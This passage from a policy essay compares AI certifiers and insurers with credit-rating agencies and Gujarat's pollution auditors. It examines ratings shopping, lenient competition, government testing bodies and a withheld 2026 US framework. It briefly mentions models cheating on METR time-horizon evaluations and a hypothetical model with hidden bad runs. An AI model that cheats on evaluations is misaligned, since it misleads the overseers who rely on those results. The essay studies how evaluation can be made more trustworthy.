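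Charging investors instead does not fully remove the conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Many investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit when a generous rating lets them earn a high yield while holding less capital. Business customers could have a similar incentive with AI certificates. A bank that wants to use a cheap agent, and needs a certificate to satisfy its own regulators, may prefer a less thorough certifier.

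### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat's courts required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had safeguards that would seem strong in an AI bill. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three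 years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports and shut down a plant that broke the pollution limits.

Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it assumed they were unreliable.

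The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists picked about half at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool instead of letting the plants pay. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
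- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check, but the engineers did not announce their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants still under the old system. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions in both groups. One of the pollutants was particulate matter, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in smoke.

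| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% were over it. The cluster of readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) suggests that auditors were making up numbers chosen to avoid attention. They may also have invented some readings for clean plants, since writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than properly measuring a low figure.

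The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they worked under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors volunteering. These auditors reported much more honestly once honest reports no longer lost them business, whether or not some psychologists are right that auditors who are close to a client cannot stay impartial even if they try.

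Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator gave its most severe penalties in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

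Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomized. They doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, because an unwatched auditor could keep the extra money. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the estimated drop in pollution. Two years may be too short to see whether plants or auditors learn to bribe the people who do the repeat checks.

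Still, the economists tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, and software now picks the auditor so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

### Why the American reforms stalled

After 2008 the United States came close to adopting something similar for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. Issuers would still have paid for ratings, but a board under the SEC would have chosen which agency gave each new mortgage security or similar product its first rating. The board could have sent more work to agencies with better records.

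Negotiators from the two houses of Congress weakened the amendment before it became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's main reform law. They told the SEC to study the idea first and let it decide whether a new system was necessary. Critics said that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The SEC published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never created the board.

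Congress did expose rating agencies to more legal liability, but the change lasted only days in practice. Accountants and other experts who let a company quote their opinions in the offering documents for a public sale of securities can be sued if those opinions are misleading. The SEC had exempted the recognized rating agencies from this rule, and Dodd-Frank removed the exemption in July 2010. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. The SEC's own rules required issuers of many securities backed by car loans and other debts to disclose those ratings, so these issuers could not legally sell new securities to the public. The SEC quickly announced that it would not act against issuers that left the ratings out, at first for six months and then indefinitely.

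The agencies won because the market could not function without them. AI certifiers would have the same power if a law required developers to hire a certifier and there were only two or three to choose from. They could refuse to work until the government protected them from lawsuits, and the FRONTIER Act would grant most of that protection from the start. Rating agencies could still be sued under older laws, though. In 2015, seven years after the crash, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its mortgage ratings.

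Smaller reforms did take effect, but none took away the client's choice of examiner. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay them up front for reviewing mortgage securities. Until then an agency might earn little from a deal unless the bank chose to use its rating. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a body to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies, and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen recommended it. The Senate investigators of 2011 suggested that the SEC rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, a mild version of Gujarat's accuracy pay, but Insurance Journal was already warning that their proposals might come to nothing.

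### Should developers hire their own certifiers?

An August 2026 article in AI Frontiers argued that developers should not be able to hire their own evaluators. The proposals it criticizes include the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot. Under these plans, the developer would typically choose and pay the certifier, which gives the certifier a financial reason to be lenient. The article favors compulsory insurance because an insurer that judged a developer too leniently would risk its own capital.

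The evidence from bond ratings and the Gujarat audits supports the first half of this argument. The second half needs qualifying, because a developer also chooses and pays its insurer. An insurer that misjudges the risk may have to pay claims, but whether that is enough to offset the conflict of interest depends on the amounts at stake.

Suppose an evaluator makes $5 million a year from Heron's developer and has a 50% chance of losing the account if it insists on expensive fixes. Insisting on them would then cost it an expected $2.5 million. Suppose also that approving Heron without the fixes creates a 1% chance of a disaster that year.

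- A certifier whose whole business is worth $50 million, and would not survive the scandal, risks an expected $500,000 by letting Heron through. It makes more money by being lenient.
- An insurer that would have to pay out $300 million risks $3 million, so it does slightly better by being strict.
- A firm that designs and sells the policy, but leaves nine-tenths of the loss to other insurers, risks $300,000. It has even less reason to be strict than the certifier.

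Unlike a certifier, an insurer can also cover Heron as it is and charge more. This option makes it less likely to fool itself about the risk, but the public may learn nothing, because insurance terms are usually private while certificates are public. The Institute for Law & AI notes, however, that an insurer directly benefits from any reduction in risk after it has sold the policy. Large and unpredictable losses also force it to set aside more capital. A certifier gets no such benefit when a developer becomes safer after the report.

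The 2008 crash showed that insurers may not examine risks more carefully just because their own money is at stake. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage-related securities, and its exposure reached $79 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of these contracts. Regulators had not made the company set aside capital to back its promises, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. AIG had far more at stake than any rating agency, but it seems to have relied on the same optimistic view of mortgages as the rest of the market.

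Supporters of certifiers answer that licensing can control the conflict of interest. The government would decide which certifiers are competent and independent, and could put a lenient one out of business. The FRONTIER Act has rules on conflicts of interest, and Anthropic's draft bill would forbid fees that depend on the result. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, wants professional bodies to keep public registers of people who provide AI assurance, investigate complaints and publish disciplinary outcomes. It also wants assurance providers to carry insurance against their own mistakes once such cover is widely available, which would give insurers a reason to check certifiers.

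Most of these protections existed in Gujarat before the experiment. The state licensed the auditors and limited how long they could stay with a client, but auditors still falsely reported numbers below the legal limits. A ban on fees that depend on the result would help a little, but a certifier with a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year. The rating agencies had the same problem after Cuomo's agreement.

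The changes that worked in Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the plant and let someone else repeat the measurements. A government could do both for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, as Anthropic's published framework reportedly suggested, and a public office could assign the certifiers. Evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so it would make sense for each assignment to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

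Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where two engineers who measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar numbers. Two honest evaluators can get different results from Heron. One that ran 149 long jobs would have about a 5% chance of seeing no bad runs, so if a second evaluator then found three, the first might have been unlucky. But an honest evaluator would miss the problem in three separate rounds of 149 jobs only about once in 8,000 tries, so repeated misses would be good evidence of carelessness or worse. For catastrophes that have never happened, nobody has a true value to compare a report with, so a repeat check could show only whether the certifier did the work it claimed.

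Insurers and certifiers may also need each other. Allen wants governments to license verification organizations partly to help insurers, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) predicts that independent verification would allow an insurance market for frontier AI to develop. The insurer could then hire the certifier. It would want an accurate assessment because it would lose money if the certifier understated the risk, at least as long as the insurer kept a large share of that risk and didn't badly want the developer's business.

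### Conflicts on the insurers' side

AIUC does several jobs that accounting reformers wanted to separate. It writes the standard, helps customers meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. An accountant who sells advice to a company and then audits the results has a reason not to find fault with the advice, which is why Congress restricted the practice. AIUC could face the same temptation when it tests safeguards it has just helped a customer install.

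An outside auditor reviews the evidence, but AIUC decides which firms may do these audits, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to stay on good terms with both AIUC and the customer. The insurers that back the policies provide better protection because they can drop AIUC if its certificates turn out to be worthless. How well they provide it depends on how much information they get and whether they check any of it themselves. AIUC would have a stronger reason to be strict if it kept a substantial share of each loss, and outsiders could judge its incentives better if it published the size of that share.

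An insurer that writes the standard also has an interest in how lawsuits turn out. If victims must prove negligence, a company can point out that it followed a recognized standard. A lenient standard is easier to follow and so easier to use as a defense, which could save the insurer money on claims. A strict one might save it more by preventing accidents, but only the kinds of accident the insurer covers.

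Ownership is another source of conflicts of interest. Anthropic's models power many of the agents that AIUC might test, and Anthropic's Ben Mann is one of AIUC's investors. AIUC would look more independent as an examiner of Anthropic's products without him, though one investor does not control a company, and Mann may simply think the business is useful. The conflict would be much greater at the mutual insurer that AIUC's founders have proposed, because the developers would own it outright and pay its examiners, as the plants in Gujarat paid theirs.

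Some participants in this debate also fund others. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) lists AIUC and Fathom among the early funders of AVERI, the institute behind the AI Assurance Levels. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, said that AIUC gave money because it considered audits valuable for checking compliance with the standards it was writing. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried," Brundage told Kahn, adding that they wanted more accountability.

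These gifts are less troubling than a developer paying its own certifier. AVERI does not carry out audits, has disclosed its funders, and had raised $7.5 million from several sources by January 2026. Someone who works at an AI company may well want it to face tougher scrutiny. But employees often own shares in their companies, and AIUC stands to sell more policies if audits become normal. So when AVERI recommends audits and AIUC recommends insurance that relies on them, their opinions are not fully independent.

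Evaluators can also depend on a developer that pays them nothing. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic could not threaten to withhold a fee, but it could decline to invite METR back. For a small research group whose reputation rests on seeing the newest models first, losing access might hurt as much as losing a client. Paying evaluators from a central pool of money would not solve this problem unless they also had a right to access.

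## What competition between evaluators does to standards

A developer that declines to invite METR back can invite someone else. Supporters of private evaluation mostly welcome that freedom, because an evaluator that can lose customers has a reason to improve. Fathom wants a "competitive marketplace" of licensed certifiers. Ball expects competition to stop the rules from growing more complicated and expensive, and to make room for specialists, such as a certifier for open-weight models only. Insurers could compete on judgment as well as price, since one that was good at recognizing careful developers could charge them less than its rivals did and still make a profit.

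Evaluators may compete by being lenient. Whether they do depends largely on whether buyers can tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and on how soon people discover mistakes.

### When competition improves evaluation

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite research that found competition had good effects on stock analysts. Analysts work under fairly good conditions, since the investors who use their forecasts pay for them, at least indirectly, and the forecasts are mostly short-term, so everyone soon learns who was right. Bond ratings differ in both respects, because the issuer pays and an agency often rates a bond 10 or even 20 years before it falls due. Competition between rating agencies isn't always harmful, though. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P began to compete with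 the established agency, A.M. Best.

Some evaluation of AI resembles the analysts' work. For example, a warranty provider that overrates a system for reading invoices may find out within months. But with a certificate about catastrophic risk, the developer chooses the certifier, the public relies on the result, and a mistake may stay hidden for decades.

Competition can lower standards even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose one certifier offers to examine Heron with hour-long tests for $300,000, and another wants $2 million to run 149 three-day jobs and check the results. The developer has not noticed the bad runs in its logs, so it expects to pass either way and chooses the cheaper certifier. The more thorough certifier loses the contract and may have to shorten its tests to stay in business.

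Customers can refuse weak certificates only if they can tell which ones are weak. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the work of assurance firms "varies enormously." Some firms attack a system to find where it breaks, some ask doctors or insurance adjusters to judge it, and others sell software that customers use to run their own tests. A hospital choosing between two certified products may not know how to compare their certificates.

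Customers may not want strict evaluators. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends." Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond don't want the agency to downgrade it. Likewise, a company that has built its business on a certified model would not want the certifier to withdraw its certificate.

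### Shopping for a verdict

Ratings shopping means seeking several evaluators' opinions and using only the most favorable. It can mislead the public even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three evaluators independently has an 80% chance of failing an unsafe model. The model would pass 20% of the time if the developer had to use one particular evaluator, but 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if the developer could use the best of the three results. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five certifiers, according to AI Frontiers. Under the same assumptions, an unsafe model would pass at least one of five certifiers 67% of the time.

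To see how this affects a certificate's value, suppose that each evaluator passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and that half of all models are unsafe.

| How the verdict is reached | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Share of passed models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| The developer uses the best of three | 48.8% | 99.9% | 33% |
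| All three verdicts are public and the majority decides | 10.4% | 97.2% | 10% |

Three evaluators are much better than one if the public sees all their verdicts, but much worse if the developer chooses which verdict to show.

These figures assume that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If all three ran the same test, they would agree, and a developer would gain nothing by shopping among them. Ball and Hadfield want competition to produce a variety of methods, but that variety also makes shopping worthwhile.

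In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this idea to explain why ratings became inflated only decades after issuers began paying for them. They argued that the rated products had become more complex, so honest agencies disagreed more. Suppose an investment has a 10% chance of default. If it is simple, three agencies might estimate 9%, 10% and 11%, and the issuer can gain little by publishing only the lowest figure. If it is complex, they might estimate 4%, 10% and 16%. The average is still correct, but the issuer can publish only the 4% estimate.

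Honest evaluators can disagree widely about frontier models because the models are so complex. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Evaluators who treated cheating differently could therefore have published very different figures, and a developer that wanted its model to look less capable, and so less dangerous, could have picked the lowest.

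Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, consider rating agencies that can lie. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets an imperfect indication of which. The agency proposes a rating, truthful or inflated, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Some investors understand the agency's incentives. Others are "trusting" and take any published rating at face value, perhaps because checking it would cost too much or because their own regulators look only at the rating. An agency that inflates a rating damages its reputation if the investment later defaults.

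A second rating agency can give investors more information, but it also lets the issuer try again for a good rating. An issuer with one good rating and one bad one publishes only the good one, and trusting investors then buy more than they should. In Bolton and colleagues' model, one honest agency produces a better outcome than two competing agencies, whether or not the two are honest. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. When they extended the model so that an agency caught inflating would lose its future sales, a single agency always produced a better outcome than two.

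The result requires trusting buyers, such as a hospital whose regulator asks only whether a product has a certificate. Bolton and colleagues also describe research by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole on sellers who try the strictest certifier first and go to an easier one if they fail. This strategy works only if outsiders can't see the failure.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of US corporate bonds. The third agency, Fitch, dates from 1913 but stayed small until new managers took over in 1989. It then grew, partly by merging with and buying other agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% among airlines, shipping companies and other transport firms.

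Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study competition, asking whether Moody's and S&P rated companies differently in industries where Fitch had gained more market share. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. Their data cover 1995 to 2006.

Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, ratings from the two older agencies were about a fifth of a step higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step, for instance from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at other times and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence for it weakened.

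The ratings also became less informative about both default risk and the interest rates that investors demanded. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely as better-rated companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. These figures come from just one version of the analysis.

Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had expanded in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway, or where defaults were unusually hard to predict. Fitch's market share was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for debt, and accounting figures predicted defaults no worse where Fitch had a large share. Ratings shopping can't easily explain the results either, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think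 the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits the older agencies could expect, which gave those agencies less reason to protect their reputations.

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged this. They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no relation between that share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. They concluded that competition does not seem to inflate ratings.

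*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another competitor, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient itself, so a lenient rival doesn't always make the others more lenient. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

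It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that competition lowered the quality of bond ratings. Evaluators of AI would face worse conditions. A rating agency can judge a company from its public accounts and publish a rating the company doesn't want, but an AI developer can hide an unwelcome verdict or prevent one by withholding access. Issuers of mortgage securities could also withhold information, and the ratings of those securities failed much more badly than corporate ratings.

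### When reputation is not enough

Reputation sometimes keeps evaluators honest, as they often say it does. Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Those agencies rated thousands of companies, and observers could check the ratings against a steady stream of defaults.

Reputation is a weaker check on evaluators when their mistakes rarely come to light. In the simplest version of Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency weighs the profit from a false rating against the future profits it would lose if caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, honesty pays only when those future profits are worth more than 1/*p* times the immediate gain. That multiple is 2 for a bad investment that is 50% likely to default, and 1,000 for an AI model with one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe.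 If a lenient verdict on that AI model brought in an extra year's fees, a certifier that cared only about money would have to value its future business at more than 1,000 years of fees to stay honest.

Bolton and colleagues summarize a 2009 model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a single rating agency builds trust by being accurate, then exploits that trust by selling inflated ratings. The agency has less reason to tell the truth when more of its business comes from complex products. A certifier could similarly build its reputation by examining customer-service chatbots, where mistakes show up quickly, then use that reputation to sell certificates for frontier models, where mistakes take longer to show up.

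Frontier developers would also be unusually valuable clients. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a credit rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it large or repeat business. The SEC found that in a sample of deals based on risky home loans, 12 firms had arranged 80% of the business. Other studies found that agencies rated big issuers of complex securities more favorably, and that issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them good ratings early on.

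The model predicts that leniency is worst in boom times, when fees are high, buyers are trusting and failures are rare. One study found that the quality of mortgage ratings fell as sales surged from 2005 to mid-2007. Certifiers could face similar temptations if frontier AI keeps growing quickly without a catastrophe.

High profits from careful work may not be enough to keep an evaluator honest if careless work pays even better. Some economists think evaluators need high profits to stay honest, because an evaluator that expects large profits for years has more to lose from a scandal. But Moody's had operating margins above 50% for six years in a row and still gave its top rating to thousands of bad mortgage securities.

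### How insurers compete

A lenient insurer will eventually face claims that its premiums don't cover, but it may win customers for years first. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage, for an expected cost of $10 million a year. A careful insurer charges $12 million and insists on reading the developer's logs. A rival charges $7 million and doesn't ask to inspect anything. The rival wins the contract and has a 77% chance of going five years without a claim. By then it has collected $35 million and seems to have judged the risk better than the careful insurer. If the annual chance of an accident were only 1%, the chance of five years without a claim would be 95%.

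The rival may be undercharging on purpose. Trout explains that insurers often enter a new market by selling limited cover and using the resulting claims to work out what to charge. Lower prices bring in more customers and therefore more data, which insurers hope will give them an advantage later. Some researchers also suspect that when claims take decades to arrive, as they did with asbestos, underwriters charge too little and leave their successors to deal with the consequences.

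Competition can also discourage insurers from making their customers safer. If an insurer spends $2 million helping a developer fix its agents, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer developer a lower premium the next year. Allen adds that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Insurers that can't judge those things will tend to compete on price instead. Cyber insurers, for example, asked fewer questions when claims were low and more after heavy losses.

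Regulators require insurers, but not certifiers, to hold enough capital to pay claims. They intervene as that capital runs down and can take over a failing insurer. This limits how far an insurer can undercharge, at least for risks the regulators understand. Trout would also accept only insurers with a strong financial rating, such as an A from A.M. Best. He warns that there could be a race to the bottom without such a rule, though he doesn't expect the effect to be large. With the rule, the quality of AI insurance would depend partly on a rating agency.

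### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer is to have only one, as Trout proposes. He cites evidence, including a study of housing insurance in Switzerland, that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But if the only insurer overlooked long jobs like Heron's, no competitor could win customers by testing them. Developers also couldn't tell whether a high premium reflected their risk or the insurer's lack of competition.

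Trout also points out that if victims have to prove negligence, a monopoly insurer would want every developer to meet the industry's usual standard but might not want that standard to rise. It might even oppose a developer that wanted to do better, because the other developers it insures would then look negligent. Liability without fault, which Trout prefers, would avoid this because the insurer would pay for the damage whether or not the developer was negligent.

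Assigning evaluators by lot, as Gujarat now does with its pollution auditors, keeps several evaluators in business but stops developers from choosing among them. In the example above, an unsafe model's chance of passing would fall from 48.8% back to 20%. But an evaluator with a better method would get no more work than one with a worse method, so evaluators would have less reason to improve. A lottery might also match a developer with an evaluator that doesn't understand its product. Separate lotteries for different kinds of model would help, if each had enough evaluators.

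Developers could remain free to choose their evaluators if they had to publish every opinion they sought. Bolton and colleagues find that this rule eliminates the problem in their model, provided the issuer also pays the rating agency before learning the result. Paying in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, and publishing every rating prevents the issuer from hiding a bad one. Publication also makes it useful to have evaluators with different methods, because readers can compare them.

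A developer could ask evaluators informally how they would treat its model and hire only the one that sounded most lenient. Bolton and colleagues warn of the same problem with rating agencies and suggest that a regulator might have to audit these conversations. They also note that an agency paid in advance has less reason to work hard, so someone would have to check its methods.

Compulsory publication might also lead developers to invite fewer evaluators, because many outside evaluations are still voluntary and even a safe model would have a 27% chance of failing at least one of the three in the example. A law could instead require every developer to get two or three opinions and publish them. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this works better than letting issuers choose, but developers would have to pay for more examinations, and evaluators could charge high fees because developers couldn't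 refuse to buy.

Ball relies mainly on the threat of revoking licenses. In his plan, if the government revoked a certifier's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, not just the one that caused the harm. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, because it would also punish careful developers that had chosen the same certifier in good faith.

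If only one small developer used a lax certifier, the government could revoke the certifier's license without much disruption. If all the largest developers used it, the threat of revocation would matter most but be least believable, because revocation would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once and officials might hesitate. Developers could then protect themselves by choosing the same lenient certifier. The government would also often learn that a certifier was lax only after a disaster. Ball's plan includes regular government audits and license renewals, which could catch some problems earlier, but the auditors would need a way to recognize a lax certifier before anything went wrong.

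Repeat checks by government are the most direct way to tell good certifiers from poor ones. Officials could redo a sample of each certifier's tests. They could also send certifiers models with known hidden flaws, without identifying them, to test for dangers that have never caused an accident. Suppose the government used ten such models and required a certifier to catch at least six. A certifier that catches 80% of flaws would pass 97% of the time, while one that catches only 40% would pass 17% of the time.

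These checks would be expensive, and the government would need experts to design them. Certifiers might also concentrate on the kinds of flaw the government usually plants. If the government penalized every certifier that disagreed with its own tests, they might all copy its methods and repeat its mistakes. To avoid this, the government could judge certifiers by how many flaws they found, let them choose how to look, and assign more work to those with the best results. Certifiers would then regain some of the reward for better methods that they lose under a plain lottery, and developers still couldn't choose their examiner.

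## Can government evaluators stay capable and independent?

A government that assigned certifiers by lottery, or tested them on models with hidden flaws, would need its own skilled evaluators, and they would have to be free to report findings that embarrass a minister or a favored company. Events in the United States during 2026 show how hard it can be to meet both requirements.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

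At the start of 2026, CAISI was the federal government's main tester of AI models. ABC News reports that the government hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new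 group work that CAISI was already doing.

The security worry is reasonable. A report that ranks models by how well they attack networks also shows criminals which one to use, and a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard shows others how to do it. But an evaluator can leave out those details or wait to publish until the developer has fixed the flaw. The British institute, for instance, published its findings on Mythos.

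Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI resume publishing. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The halt was not total, since CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but both models are also Chinese. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, and the center was still not publishing in November.

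The choice of models may have an innocent explanation. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so CAISI's report revealed no developer's secrets, while American companies share unreleased models in confidence. Even so, if an agency describes the weaknesses of foreign models but not domestic ones, readers can't tell whether the domestic ones are safer.

### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the executive order's voluntary framework for early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three of the companies most likely to be examined therefore helped shape the rules. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but a US agency writing a binding rule usually has to publish a draft and let everyone comment.

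The White House decided not to publish the final text either, and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." It leaves out open models. Some in the industry told Semafor they worried that companies that had not been briefed might stay out of a process they knew little about. Because the system is voluntary, those companies' models would then go untested.

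On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participants and the legal basis. It sued on September 1. A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

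The refusal came on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it was holding back:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and advice |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record of the legal basis | 7 | Internal deliberations and advice |
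| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's strongest case is for withholding the 28 messages. It says it drew up the partner lists from AI companies' confidential customer lists, and a thief seeking an unreleased hacking model could use the partner lists to find out who already has one. Its case for withholding the framework looks weaker. The national security exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. The executive order classified the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework, and in August a White House official seemed to treat the text as unclassified, telling Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." A judge could ask when and why the government classified the framework. Bot Mutiny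 had found no ruling by November 6.

A ruling may come too late to be of much use. Protect Democracy argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks," because new models were already going through the review. The messages to AI companies support this, as they run from June 25 to September 17, so the government was clearing partners for early access more than a month before it finished the framework.

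### Requests that are hard to refuse

The executive order rules out a license requirement, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

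*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime." Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in a statute. That protects a developer willing to sue, but courts have nothing to review when a developer goes along with an informal request.

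Critics also doubt that the government had the expertise to make these decisions well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts" and called the approvals "almost vibes-based," as quoted by PYMNTS. Khan may be partisan, and the National Security Agency (NSA) does employ hacking experts. But the government has published neither its tests nor its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether its experts made the decisions.

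### First access for American agencies

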